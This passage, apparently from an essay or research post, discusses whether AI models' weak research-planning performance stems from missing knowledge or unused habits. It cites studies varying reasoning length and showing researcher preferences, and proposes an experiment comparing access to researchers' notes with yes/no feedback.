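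Low scores are equally hard to attribute, since some improve without any new knowledge. Fable 5 agreed with the TASTE labels 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. It began to predict results in numbers and to write down in advance what would make it stop an experiment, both habits of careful researchers. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval includes zero. Thinking longer can't give a model information it never received, so Opus 5.0 must have already learned these habits and not been using them.

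A better way to test whether models lack knowledge is to give it to them. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Models often used the examples only to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A few examples may be too little to learn from, and nobody has yet tried giving models the unpublished material behind a project.

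Kirgis and colleagues could do this in future studies, because they work with the people who wrote the original papers. One agent could receive those researchers' early notes, failed pilot experiments and messages. A second agent could receive none of this material but could ask the same researchers at any time for a yes or no on whether its current plan was worth continuing. If the notes helped much more than the answers did, missing knowledge would be the more likely obstacle. If the answers helped more, the agent probably had enough knowledge to produce a better plan but failed to detect that it needed one.
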